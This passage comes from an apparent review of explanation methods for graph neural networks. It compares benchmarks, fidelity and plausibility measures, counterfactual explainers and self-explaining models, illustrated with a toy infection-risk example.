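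Plausibility and fidelity also differed in Shapes, where several pairings had a plausibility close to 1 but a fidelity of no more than 0.6 or 0.7. Longa and colleagues suggest that leaving out a few parts of the house may be enough to spoil the prediction. They recommend using both measures, because a large gap between them is a sign that the network relies on different parts of the graph from those people consider important.

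Measuring only fidelity avoids the problem of wrong reference explanations but makes the results more vulnerable to distribution shift. Kosan and colleagues visualized some of the explanations from their benchmark and found that those with good statistical scores did not always match human judgement. They call for more datasets with annotated correct explanations. Nerini and colleagues instead evaluate without such annotations, because they think an explanation should describe the model even where the model differs from what people expect.

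### Changes to the graph, the seed and the architecture

GNNX-BENCH, by Kosan and colleagues, covers only perturbation methods. It compares seven explainers that look for a part of the graph that preserves the prediction, and scores each by the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when only the explanation is kept. No method did best on every dataset. RCExplainer, for example, did very well on MUTAG but poorly on IMDB-B and Graph-SST2. Kosan and colleagues recommend RCExplainer or GNNExplainer overall. SubgraphX, the winner of the first comparison, took about 26.5 hours to explain 435 molecules, so the team ran it only on the test graphs.

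Larger explanations did not always preserve the prediction better. On MUTAG, adding the edges PGExplainer ranked next sometimes changed a correct prediction into a wrong one. An explainer scores each edge separately, but the effect of an edge depends on which edges are already included.

Small changes to the input also changed the explanations. Kosan and colleagues added a few random edges to each graph and compared the new explanations with the originals. Adding more edges reduced the overlap for all the methods, and GNNExplainer and CF², which fit a new mask to every graph, were less stable than methods that reuse a trained network. Changing the features of some nodes had a similar effect, and edge changes chosen by an attacker had a larger effect than random ones. The quality of the explanations did not always change, since some methods preserved the prediction about as often with the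 extra edges as without them on the protein and IMDB-B datasets.

Explanations differed most between architectures. The table gives the Jaccard index for ten-edge explanations on IMDB-B. The first column compares runs with different seeds on the same GCN, and the second compares explanations of the GCN with those of three other architectures.

| Explainer | Different seeds | Different architectures |
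|---|---|---|
| PGExplainer | 0.67–0.76 | 0.45–0.56 |
| TAGExplainer | 0.56–0.67 | 0.35–0.47 |
| CF² | 0.32 | 0.17–0.23 |
| RCExplainer | 0.70–0.75 | 0.26–0.33 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.18–0.19 | 0.17 |

Kosan and colleagues treat the low overlap between architectures as a weakness of the explainers. Yuan and colleagues had argued against this kind of test, because two accurate networks may rely on different evidence, and a correct explainer should then give different explanations. The first column shows that RCExplainer usually gives similar explanations when it is run twice on one network, so the differences in its explanations between networks probably come mostly from the networks. GNNExplainer's explanations overlap almost as little between two runs on one network as between two networks, so they provide no evidence that the networks differ.

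The benchmark also tested four counterfactual explainers. RCExplainer did best on most datasets, but for about 91 per cent of the molecules in the AIDS dataset it found no change that reversed the prediction. Many of the changes the methods found would break a molecule into separate pieces. On the Mutagenicity dataset, 70 of RCExplainer's altered molecules were still connected, compared with about 233 expected from the original data.

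### Measuring What Matters

In July 2026, Nerini and colleagues published a benchmark designed with industrial use in mind. It covers node classification, regression (where the model predicts a number), and predictions about edges. They used five datasets for ten tasks, trained two-layer GCNs and graph attention networks, and generated about two million explanations.

Only eight explainers met the conditions set by Nerini and colleagues: saliency maps, gradient times input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, deconvolution, LRP, GNNExplainer and GraphMask. An explainer had to work for both nodes and edges, work for both classification and regression, score features and edges, and have an explicit open-source licence. These conditions ruled out PGExplainer, SubgraphX, GNN-LRP, GraphLIME and DEGREE, among others. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge a selection bias, since several methods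 designed for graphs failed the conditions and most of those that passed came from image recognition.

Two of their measures are new to graphs. Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in order of importance, that it takes to alter the prediction, with a limit of 100. Lower numbers are better. Pertinence compares this sequence with changes in random order. If $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ changes and $K$ is the effective compactness, it is the average over many random orders of

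$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left(C_{\text{explanation}}(k) < C_{\text{random}}(k)\right)$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the explanation's order lowers the output further and 0 otherwise. The table gives the averages for node classification.

| Explainer | Feature pertinence | Edge pertinence | Feature changes needed | Edge removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 |
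| Gradient times input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 |
| LRP | 0.87 | 0.75 | 35.9 | 43.1 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| Saliency maps | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Deconvolution | 0.58 | 0.84 | 67.9 | 39.6 |
| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 |

Gradient times input was close to the best on all the tasks and took less than 0.03 seconds per explanation. Integrated gradients was slightly better in some cases but took about 100 times as long. Nerini and colleagues recommend gradient times input as the default and advise against GraphMask.

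They attribute the weaker results of GNNExplainer and GraphMask to a lack of access to the model's internals. That cannot be the whole reason, because GNNExplainer trains its masks with the model's gradients and GraphMask reads the model's hidden vectors. The measures also affect the results, because they test the effect of removal, which neither method optimises.

Pertinence also has difficulty with redundant evidence. The best possible order for the edges into $t$ is $a$, $b$, $c$. Removing any single edge leaves $y$ unchanged, so the first comparison is a tie, which counts as a failure. Removing both $a$ and $b$ lowers $y$ to 0, but a random order removes both in its first two steps only a third of the time. The explanation therefore wins none of the comparisons at the first step and two thirds at the second, for a pertinence of 1/3. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random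 explanation and advise users to reject anything lower, which would exclude the best possible answer here. They acknowledge that ties can push scores below 0.5 and leave a correction to future work. Other researchers cannot easily test a correction on the same code because the library is proprietary.

### Why the results do not rank the families

The four benchmarks cover the families very unevenly. The table shows the number of explainers from each family. It lists GNN-GI under decomposition, although GNN-GI also fits the gradient family.

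| Benchmark | Gradient | Decomposition | Perturbation | Surrogate | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Longa and colleagues | 6 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Kosan and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Nerini and colleagues | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Longa and colleagues use one method each to represent the decomposition, surrogate and generation families, respectively CAM, PGM-Explainer and RG-Explainer. CAM's family is disputed, and its results are not evidence about LRP or GNN-LRP. Any win for the generation family reflects only RG-Explainer's performance on four synthetic datasets.

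Differences within a family can also be larger than those between families. In the node classification results of Nerini and colleagues, feature pertinence ranges from 0.58 to 0.94 among the five gradient methods, and LRP and GNNExplainer both score within that range. Saliency maps score 0.61 and gradient times input scores 0.94, although they use the same derivatives and differ in little more than a multiplication by the feature's value. Surrogate methods can hardly be compared with each other, because PGM-Explainer is the only one in any of the four benchmarks, which omit GraphLIME and RelEx.

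## Why benchmarks have measured the instance-based side

The four benchmarks described above compare only instance-based explainers, as is typical of the field. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, tabulate how 20 works evaluate explanations. They mark 17 as evaluating instance-based explanations and four as evaluating model-based ones. The only work they mark for both is their own, which introduces the AIM evaluation framework. The other three model-based entries (PAGE, D4Explainer and GNNInterpreter) each present a new explainer and compare it with others. The other studies of evaluation in the table cover only instance-based explanations.

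The entry for Longa et al. matches their paper, but the table is far from complete. It omits several evaluations of model-based methods, including those by Xuanyuan et al., Yue et al. and Armgaan et al., as well as the instance-based benchmarks by Yuan et al. and Kosan et al. The exact proportions therefore mean little, although adding these works would not remove the imbalance.

### Precedent, format and missing answers

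Longa and colleagues leave out model-based explainers for two reasons. These explainers differ too much for any existing evaluation setting to cover them all, and earlier benchmarks concentrated on instance-based methods. They cite six works for the second reason, and cite the same six when they exclude scores for single features.

Precedent explains the choice but does not justify it, especially since the precedent dates from a time when there were almost no model-based methods to compare. One of the six works is the survey by Yuan and colleagues. Even its revised version, which covers SubgraphX from 2021, lists XGNN as the only model-based method, and a comparison needs at least two. This changed in 2022, when *GNNInterpreter* compared its method with XGNN. Longa and colleagues themselves cite five works on model-based explainers and recommend more research on them.

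Benchmarks have continued to focus on instance-based methods. For each task and dataset, Nerini and colleagues chose 100 predictions for every explainer to explain. A model-based method doesn't explain individual predictions, so this design excludes it regardless of its quality.

The variety of outputs is a better reason. A benchmark can compute both kinds of fidelity for any mask by running the model on the part of the input that the mask selects and on the rest. The rule "at least one neighbour is infected" does not divide an input like this, and neither does a generated graph, because it was never part of a particular input.

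However, instance-based methods also produced outputs in different formats until benchmarks converted them to a common one. PGM-Explainer returns a Bayesian network, which for $t$ can show that either $a$ or $b$ is enough for a high risk score. Longa and colleagues use only a score for each node, which loses that information. A benchmark could also convert model-based explanations to a common format, though they vary enough that some detail would be lost.

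Researchers also seldom know the general rule that a trained network follows. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this even for synthetic datasets, where they treat the rule that generated the labels as a reasonable approximation.

This problem affects both kinds of explanation, so it cannot account for the imbalance. Researchers still measured the plausibility of instance-based explanations against planted motifs, and they used fidelity where they had no correct explanation to compare against. They can also check a general rule by comparing its predictions with the target model's, even without knowing the correct rule.

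### Whether model-based methods are unreliable

Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov (2026), in *Assessing the explainability of Graph Neural Networks in random graphs classification task*, give a different reason. They say model-based methods seem the most suitable for studying how a network works, but are "currently unreliable", which has led most studies to focus on instance-based ones. They neither test whether the methods are unreliable nor cite a source, though failed attempts to reproduce published results of XGNN and GNNInterpreter give the claim some support. But showing that a method is unreliable requires testing it, so suspected unreliability is a reason to include a method in a benchmark.

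Their own experiments concern GNNExplainer, an instance-based method. They trained GCNs, graph attention networks and GINs to distinguish two kinds of random graph, each with 300 nodes. Erdős–Rényi graphs have edges placed at random. Barabási–Albert graphs grow one node at a time, and new nodes tend to attach to those that already have many edges, so a few nodes end up with far more edges than the rest. Each node had four features:

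- its degree, which is its number of edges
- the average degree of its neighbours
- its clustering coefficient, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked
- its core number, the largest $k$ for which it belongs to a subgraph where every node has at least $k$ edges.

All the networks classified the graphs perfectly. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov then averaged GNNExplainer's feature weights over the nodes of each graph and compared the results across each class. They expected degree to matter most, because the two kinds of graph differ mainly in their degree distributions. But the average degree of neighbours and the core number often received similar or higher weights. The weights also changed with the number of layers, the size of the node vectors and the random seed.

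Summarising the weights over a whole class turns them into a model-based explanation. The study therefore tests an instance-based method used for a model-based purpose, and its results are not evidence against XGNN or methods that produce rules. Some of the instability may also come from the target models, since a network trained with a new seed may rely on different features. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov mention this possibility but do not separate it from instability in the explainer.

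The expectation about degree is also doubtful. A Barabási–Albert graph is usually built by adding nodes one at a time, each with the same number of edges, here three. Nearly every node then has a core number of 3, whereas core numbers vary in an Erdős–Rényi graph. A network could therefore distinguish the two by core number alone, and an explainer that gave core number the highest weight would then be right.

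### What a common test would need

A common test should use target models whose rules the testers know. They could set the weights by hand, as in the infection example, or train a network and then alter its inputs systematically to find out what it responds to. Setting the weights by hand makes the rule certain, but the weights may differ from those that training produces. The test should also include pairs of models that agree on all the available data but follow different rules. If an explainer returns the same explanation for both models, it has not identified either one's rule.

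The test also needs a way to turn every explanation into predictions for new inputs, which it can then compare with the target model's. *LogicXGNN* (2025), which extracts logical rules for each class, does this with a weighted form of agreement:

$$\text{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\, \mathbb{1}\left(\hat{y}(G) = y(G)\right)}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here $y(G)$ is the target model's prediction for a test graph $G$, $\hat{y}(G)$ is the prediction from the rules, and $w$ is a class weight that stops large classes from dominating. The rules make a prediction only if exactly one class's rule holds for the graph. If none or several hold, the graph adds nothing to the numerator but still counts in the denominator.

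The weights prevent an uninformative rule from scoring well. If the model labels three people in four high-risk, the rule "everyone is high-risk" agrees with the model 75 per cent of the time. Giving both classes the same total weight lowers the rule's score to 50 per cent.

A rule makes predictions directly, but we have to interpret other explanations first, and how we do so can change their score. Suppose we test explanations of the infection model on four people with three neighbours each, of whom none, one, two and three are infected. The model gives a low risk score only to the person with no infected neighbours.

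| Explanation | Predict high risk if | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| "At least one neighbour is infected" | the rule is true | 4 of 4 |
| A generated graph with three infected neighbours | the neighbourhood contains this graph | 2 of 4 |
| The same graph, and one with three healthy neighbours for low risk | the neighbourhood is closer to the first graph | 3 of 4 |
| An average importance score of 1/2 per infected neighbour | the scores add up to at least 1/2 | 4 of 4 |
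| The same average score | the scores add up to more than 1/2 | 3 of 4 |

Testers would therefore have to fix the interpretation before seeing the results. Or they could ask people to predict the model's outputs from the explanations. Participants who read no explanation might still guess that infected neighbours raise the risk, so the test would need a control group who saw none.

Finally, the test should measure coverage, or how much of the model's behaviour an explanation accounts for. A rule can be right whenever it applies and still apply to very few inputs. The test inputs should also go beyond the range of the training data. Two of the earlier infection models give the same output for everyone with up to three infected neighbours but different outputs for a person with four. A test without such a person could not show that an explanation fits only one of them.

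*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) comes close to such a test for SGCs, simplified graph networks with no nonlinear functions between layers. It reports the fidelity of a set of rules, the number of rules, their average length and the share of test nodes each rule covers. On PubMed, its method reached 99.9 per cent fidelity with 31 rules, while LogicXGNN reached 69.7 per cent with 153. On Cora, its method reached 90.7 per cent with 77 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 78.6 per cent with 318.

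The number of rules matters because a person could use 77 rules to look up a prediction without understanding how the model works as a whole. The method's explanations of single nodes come with guarantees, but these are lost when the explanations are combined into general rules.

The comparison covers two methods that both produce rules, so it doesn't need to interpret other kinds of output. The wider comparison by Armgaan and colleagues had to do so, and its strict subgraph matching may explain some of the earlier methods' poor results. In both papers, the developers of one of the methods compared ran the comparison.

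### AIM and models that contain their explanations

AIM has ten measures. Two compare explanations with known answers, five assess other properties of instance-based explanations, and three assess other properties of model-based ones. Proszewska and Siddharth apply it mainly to graph kernel networks. Such a network learns a set of small graphs, called filters, compares them with the neighbourhood of each node, and predicts the class from the similarity scores. In AIM, the filters serve as the network's model-based explanation. The study also includes a prototype network, which compares learned vectors with those of subgraphs, and two ordinary architectures, a GIN and a graph attention network.

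The accuracy of a model-based explanation is

$$A_2 = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \min_i\, \text{GED}(H_i, E_j)$$

where the $H_i$ are the filters or prototypes, the $E_j$ are the $k$ graphs that count as correct, and GED is the edit distance, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The formula looks for the filter closest to each correct graph. Adding filters can therefore never lower the score, even if the model gives the new ones no weight in its predictions. The correct graphs also come from the data, not from the model.

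Edit distance can also be small between graphs from different classes. In BA-2Motifs, the house that marks one class is the other class's five-node ring with one extra edge. A network whose filters included the ring but nothing closer to the house would still score well. In the experiments, the three existing networks with filters or prototypes scored between 0.68 and 0.83 on three datasets. The results include no score for random filters, so these scores are hard to judge.

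Two further measures test what AIM calls correctness:

$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \text{IoU}\left(h(G), h'(G)\right)$$

Here $h(G)$ is the part of graph $G$ that an explainer selects, and $h'(G)$ is the part it selects after random changes to the filters. IoU is the Jaccard index of the two parts' node sets. One measure replaces the features of each filter node with probability 1/2, and the other adds or removes the edge between each pair of filter nodes with the same probability. If the model relies on its filters, such large changes should alter the explanations of its predictions.

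This works only if the filters are parameters of the model. Suppose GNNInterpreter generates a graph to explain a trained GIN. Changing that graph has no effect on the GIN or on the explanations of its predictions. With a deterministic explainer, the overlap would be 1 and $M$ would be 0, however accurate the generated graph was. Proszewska and Siddharth define these measures only for kernel and prototype networks. Their third model-based measure, redundancy, uses the similarity scores that such networks compute, so it also excludes generators applied after training. The edit-distance measure needs only a set of graphs, so it could be applied to generators, but the experiments do not include any.

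Even for kernel networks, a high $M$ does not prove that the filters matter. If two runs of an explainer share only 60 per cent of their nodes when nothing has changed, altering an irrelevant filter would still give an $M$ of about 0.4. This matters in practice because Proszewska and Siddharth found low consistency in all the kernel and prototype networks. Their main result is that changing the filters or prototypes often had little effect on the explanations, which suggests that the models may not use them as intended. This result is harder to dismiss, because instability would have made the effect look larger.

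They used these findings to design XGKN, a new kernel network based on KerGNN. On BA-2Motifs, the accuracy of XGKN's instance-based explanations was 0.50, compared with 0.33 for KerGNN's. The accuracy of its model-based explanations was 0.77, compared with 0.68. But they used the same measures to guide the design and to evaluate the result, so the improvement does not show that people understand XGKN better.

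The instance-based scores also depend on a cut-off, which Proszewska and Siddharth chose to maximise accuracy wherever they had correct answers. A user without correct answers could not choose it this way. On BAMultiShapes, another synthetic dataset, moving the cut-off by 0.1 in either direction lowered XGKN's accuracy from 0.31 to about 0.2, though Proszewska and Siddharth report that such differences were not statistically significant.

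AIM therefore evaluates both kinds of explanation, but only for networks that contain their own model-based explanations. It cannot show whether a generated graph or a set of rules would better explain an ordinary trained GCN. It also does not test whether the filters help people predict what the network will do.

### What the imbalance costs

Existing benchmarks give little guidance to researchers who want to understand a whole model. Cvetković and Mitrović Dankulov chose GNNExplainer for their graph classification study because it scores features, but Longa and colleagues had excluded feature scores from their benchmark. Nerini and colleagues later evaluated feature scores, but not for graph classification.

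Good average results can also hide poor explanations. GraphSAGE's explanations had the highest average plausibility in node classification, but Longa and colleagues found that the masks varied greatly from node to node. They caution against relying on single masks to understand a model, and consider explanations of a lazy network's default class useless and potentially misleading.

An explainer can even have perfect fidelity without revealing the model's rule. If every high-risk person in a dataset has exactly two infected neighbours, an explainer that always selects both has perfect removal and keep-only fidelity for the original infection model and for $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$. But for a person with one infected neighbour, the original model gives a risk score of 1 and the second model gives 0. Someone who had read every explanation could not tell which score to expect.

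## What the categories leave out

The four families of methods in the survey by Yuan and colleagues show what counted towards a prediction. Importance scores are of little or no use to a person with a high risk score who wants to know what would lower it, or to a person with a score of 0 who wants to know why nothing raised it.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the input that changes the prediction. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2022) writes the requirement as $\Phi(x) \neq \Phi(x')$, where $\Phi$ is the target model, $x$ the original input and $x'$ the altered one. For models that predict a number, the distance between the two predictions must reach a threshold. In one of the survey's examples, a model predicts that the antibiotic cephalexin will not cure an infection, and the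 counterfactual is the change that would turn the molecule into amoxicillin, which would cure the infection.

For $t$, the counterfactual explanation is to remove the edges from both infected neighbours. Scores of 1/2 for each infected neighbour do not show that both edges must be removed, because the model $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ gives the same scores even though removing either edge is enough.

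CF-GNNExplainer searches for such changes in node classification. As Kakkad and colleagues describe it, the method multiplies the adjacency matrix of the computation graph by a binary matrix $P$, whose zeros mark the edges to delete:

$$\tilde{A}_v = P \odot A_v$$

It finds $P$ by minimising a loss with two parts. One pushes the prediction away from the original class, and the other penalises deleting edges. Saturation can make a gradient-based search fail. If the edges of $t$ start with weights near 1, weakening one slightly doesn't change $y$, so the first part of the loss has no gradient and the second pushes the search towards deleting nothing.

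CF² combines this search with the one that GNNExplainer makes. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, call GNNExplainer's approach factual reasoning, because it looks for a part of the graph that is sufficient for the prediction. Counterfactual reasoning looks for a part that is necessary, in the sense that the prediction changes without it. CF² looks for the smallest edge mask $M$ and feature mask $F$ that meet both conditions for the predicted class $\hat{y}$:

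$$\underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ P_\Phi(c \mid A \odot M,\ X \odot F) = \hat{y}$$

$$\underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ P_\Phi(c \mid A - A \odot M,\ X - X \odot F) \neq \hat{y}$$

In practice it relaxes the count of selected edges and features to a sum of soft weights, so that gradient descent can minimise it.

Tan and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a molecule that causes mutations because it contains nitrobenzene, a carbon ring with a nitro group attached. Factual reasoning selects the nitrobenzene but may add edges from other rings. Counterfactual reasoning may select only three edges, since deleting them already breaks the structure. Requiring both conditions selects only the complete nitrobenzene.

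That example depends on the model needing the entire structure. The table shows what each kind of reasoning gives for $t$ when one infected neighbour is enough and when the model needs two.

| Model | Smallest sufficient part | Smallest part whose removal changes the prediction | Smallest part that meets both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $y = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - s)$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |
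| $y = \text{ReLU}(s - 1)$ | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |

The two separate answers distinguish the two models, whereas the combined answer is the same for both. CF² gives a more complete list of the evidence but doesn't show how the model combines it, so the two separate answers together are more useful to someone who wants to know the rule.

### Adding edges

CF-GNNExplainer and CF² only remove parts of the input, and some predictions have no counterfactual that can be reached by removal. For example, a person with three healthy neighbours has a risk score of 0 whichever edges we delete. The smallest change that raises the score is a new edge to an infected person.

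*A Comparative Study of Counterfactual Explainers for Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and Trahanias, 2026) gives a medical example. A model trained on a network of known drug interactions predicts that drugs A and B are safe together. A method that can add edges might find that the prediction would change if A also interacted with a third drug, C. Such networks are incomplete, so that interaction would be worth checking for a patient who already takes C. Allowing added edges also makes the search larger. A graph with 25 nodes and 25 edges has 300 pairs of nodes, so a method that considers every possible edge has 12 times as many single edits to try as one that only deletes edges.

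Villia and colleagues compared six counterfactual explainers on seven graph classification datasets and four node classification datasets. They also ran a simple search that tries every combination of up to two deletions and two additions until the prediction changes. Validity is the share of inputs for which a method finds a counterfactual, and size is the average number of edges it changes. Motif proximity is the share of those changes that touch the planted motif. The table gives results for BA-2Motifs and for the molecules in BBBP.

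| Method | BA-2Motifs: validity | BA-2Motifs: size | BA-2Motifs: motif proximity | BBBP: validity | BBBP: size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple search | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 1.6 |
| GCFExplainer | 1.00 | 4.3 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 16.8 |
| CF² | 0.79 | 5.1 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 2.1 |
| D4Explainer | 0.88 | 36.7 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 10.5 |
| RSGG-CE | 0.96 | 8.5 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 4.7 |
| GIST | 0.57 | 29.6 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 28.0 |

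No method did best throughout. D4Explainer's counterfactuals for BA-2Motifs changed more edges than the average graph in either dataset has (about 25), although the simple search shows that a single change was always enough. The simple search does not scale, and it often ran out of time on the molecules. Training times also varied widely. On a set of sentences converted to graphs, D4Explainer, which is based on a diffusion model, took over 30 hours to train, while RSGG-CE took 14 seconds.

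Low motif proximity, which Villia and colleagues treat as a fault of the explainer, may be a fault of the target model. On BA-2Motifs, 40 per cent of the single changes that the simple search found did not touch the motif, yet they still reversed the prediction. These counterfactuals correctly show that the model reacts to edges that should not matter, which someone checking the model would want to know.

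For node classification, CF-GNNExplainer found a counterfactual for every node tested in BA-Shapes, Cora and PubMed, usually with one to three edge deletions. On Tree-Cycles, it found one for only 39 per cent of nodes and CF² for 35 per cent, while D4Explainer, which can also add edges, found one for every node. This is probably because deleting edges cannot create a ring, so a node outside the rings may have no counterfactual that uses deletions alone.

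The same team had earlier proposed its own method, DR-CFGNN, in *A Completion-Aware Framework for Impactful Counterfactual Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (Villia, Gouidis and colleagues, 2026). It first uses SubgraphX to find the part of the graph that supports the prediction, and deletes edges only there. A second network, trained to predict missing edges in graphs of the desired class, then proposes edges to add. This design could fail when the evidence is redundant. If SubgraphX's size limit allows only one neighbour of $t$ and it returns $a$, the method never considers deleting the edge from $b$. Because adding edges cannot lower $y$, it would then find no counterfactual.

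### Whether to divide by purpose first

In their survey, Kakkad and colleagues first divide explanation methods into factual and counterfactual. They split factual methods into self-explaining models and methods applied after training. They then sort the methods applied after training into five families, the four discussed so far plus generation. They divide counterfactual methods into those that perturb the graph, those that train a neural network to produce counterfactuals, and those that search for them.

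Dividing methods into factual and counterfactual sensibly puts the user's question first, because what was enough to produce a prediction can differ from what would change it. But the division also separates methods that work in nearly the same way. GNNExplainer and CF-GNNExplainer both learn an edge mask for one prediction, and the main difference is whether the mask should preserve the prediction or change it. CF² addresses both questions but is listed only as counterfactual. The distinction between explaining one prediction and explaining the whole model becomes secondary, so XGNN, which explains a class, is grouped with RG-Explainer, which explains single predictions.

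Purpose is better treated as a separate label for any explanation. CF-GNNExplainer would be an instance-based, counterfactual perturbation method, and GCFExplainer would be a model-based counterfactual method. The original scheme would need little change, except to its idea of a mask. A mask can only weaken existing edges, so methods that add edges also need weights for pairs of unconnected nodes.

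### RG-Explainer and the fifth family

RG-Explainer, the only generation method in the benchmark by Longa and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning to build its explanation one node at a time. According to Kakkad and colleagues, its reward depends on how closely the target model's prediction for the growing subgraph matches the original prediction, with constraints on the subgraph's size and radius. For $t$, adding either infected neighbour gives the highest possible $y$, so adding the other brings no further gain.

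Two other generation methods handle this tie differently. GFlowExplainer also adds nodes one at a time, but it learns to produce each subgraph with a probability proportional to how informative it is about the prediction. It should therefore return $a$ about as often as $b$, and repeated runs would show a user that there are two sufficient causes. GEM first measures how much the model's loss changes when each edge is removed, then trains a network to produce subgraphs from these measurements. For $t$, removing any single edge doesn't change the loss, so the measurements would provide no useful training signal.

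These methods arguably form a fifth family because they learn to construct a subgraph, whereas GNNExplainer weights existing edges. The constructed subgraph is connected at every step, and the generator can choose each new node based on what it has already included, but PGExplainer assigns each edge its probability independently.

RG-Explainer scores its candidates by running the target model on part of the input, which is how Yuan and colleagues define perturbation. SubgraphX does the same, and Kakkad and colleagues leave it in the perturbation family. SubgraphX prunes the graph and searches afresh for each input, while RG-Explainer learns a policy for growing a subgraph, but neither difference changes what the explanation means. The generation family also mixes methods that select part of a real input with methods such as XGNN, whose graphs need not resemble any input. For explaining single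 predictions, generation seems better regarded as another way to produce masks. The category is more useful when the output can contain something the input lacks, as with XGNN's graphs or a counterfactual with added edges.

### Models that produce their own explanations

One common design for a self-explaining model, which produces an explanation while making its prediction, has two parts. An extractor receives the whole graph $G$ and selects a subgraph $G_s$, and a classifier predicts the label $Y$ from that subgraph. The two parts train together. Many versions minimise

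$$-I(Y, G_s) + \beta\, I(G, G_s)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. The first term rewards a subgraph that is informative about the label, and the second penalises one that retains too much of the graph. Limiting information avoids having to fix the explanation's size in advance.

GSAT, one of the models that Kakkad and colleagues describe, gives each edge a probability $p$ and draws the edges of $G_s$ at random. It cannot compute the second term exactly, so it uses an upper bound that penalises each edge by

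$$p \log\frac{p}{\alpha} + (1 - p)\log\frac{1 - p}{1 - \alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting. The penalty is 0 when $p = \alpha$, not when $p = 0$, so an edge that doesn't help keeps the probability $\alpha$.

Suppose that the classifier applies the infection rule, that $\alpha = 1/2$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and that $a$ and $b$ have the same probability $p$. If we again use $1 - y$ as the loss, the prediction fails only when both edges are missing, and the total is

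$$(1 - p)^2 + 0.2\left(p \log 2p + (1 - p)\log 2(1 - p)\right)$$

This is smallest at about $p = 0.84$. The edge from $c$ gets 0.5, and a reader who did not know $\alpha$ might conclude that the healthy neighbour was more than half as important as the infected ones.

Prototype models explain predictions by comparing graphs with learned examples. ProtGNN computes a vector for the whole graph, measures its similarity to several learned prototypes for each class, and predicts the class from the similarity scores. During training, it replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest training subgraph, found by Monte Carlo tree search, so that a person can view the prototype as a subgraph. An explanation of one prediction has the form "this graph is similar to that one". *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (2022) points out that prototypes can explain both a class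 and a single prediction, so such a model fits both the model-based and instance-based categories.

*Towards Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network* (Dai, 2021) applies a related idea to nodes. The model finds the labelled nodes most similar to a new node in features and local structure, and uses them both to classify it and to explain the result. For $t$, it might return three people who fell ill and had similar contacts. Importance scores cannot express this kind of explanation, which compares a node with known cases.

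### Whether built-in explanations are faithful

An explanation can be wrong even when the classifier receives only the extracted subgraph. The extractor takes the whole graph as input, so it can compute the label itself and encode it in its choice of edges. In an infection dataset, it could select one edge whenever anyone nearby is infected and two edges otherwise, regardless of which neighbours those edges come from. The classifier could then predict every label correctly by counting edges, while the explanation for $t$ might be the edge from $c$.

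Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining models with different measures of faithfulness and found limitations in both the models and the measures. Longa and colleagues likewise conclude from recent studies that such models are often unfaithful to their own explanations, a problem also found in methods applied after training.

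Part of the disagreement is about what "faithful" means. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) defines faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency, which it tests by altering everything outside the explanation, and necessity, which it tests by altering the explanation. It proves that, for some tasks, an explanation consisting of a minimal subgraph sufficient to identify the class has zero faithfulness. The edge from $a$ alone would be such a case for $t$, just as it scores 0 on the combined fidelity score described earlier. Yet this explanation correctly identifies what was enough. A model that signals through its choice of edges has a more serious fault, but a low score on this measure does not show which of the two cases produced it.

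The scheme by Yuan and colleagues could include self-explaining models if it recorded whether an explanation is produced during the prediction or afterwards. These models' explanations would still need testing, because a model doesn't necessarily depend on an explanation that is built into it.

### Built-in explanations of a whole class

Researchers had evaluated ProtGNN's prototypes only on single predictions, although the prototypes also seem to explain whole classes. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested them by masking the prototypes with the highest weights for a class. The predictions of ProtGNN and a similar model, PGIB, hardly changed. This agrees with the finding that altering the filters or prototypes of such networks often had little effect on their explanations. Redundancy could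 partly account for the small change in predictions, since masking one of two interchangeable prototypes has no effect.

Their alternative, GraphOracle, collects subgraphs by random walks that start from the nodes with the most edges. It then describes each graph $G_i$ by its similarity to every subgraph $SG_j$:

$$\psi = \exp\left(-\frac{\|z_{G_i} - z_{SG_j}\|^2}{2\theta^2}\right)$$

where the $z$ are the vectors that the network computes for them and $\theta$ is a setting. Fully connected layers turn these similarities into class scores, and the weights of the last layer say how much each class depends on each subgraph. An extra term in the loss encourages each subgraph to point to one class. Liu and colleagues report more faithful explanations than the earlier models gave, and training up to 12.76 times as fast, because GraphOracle needs no tree search.

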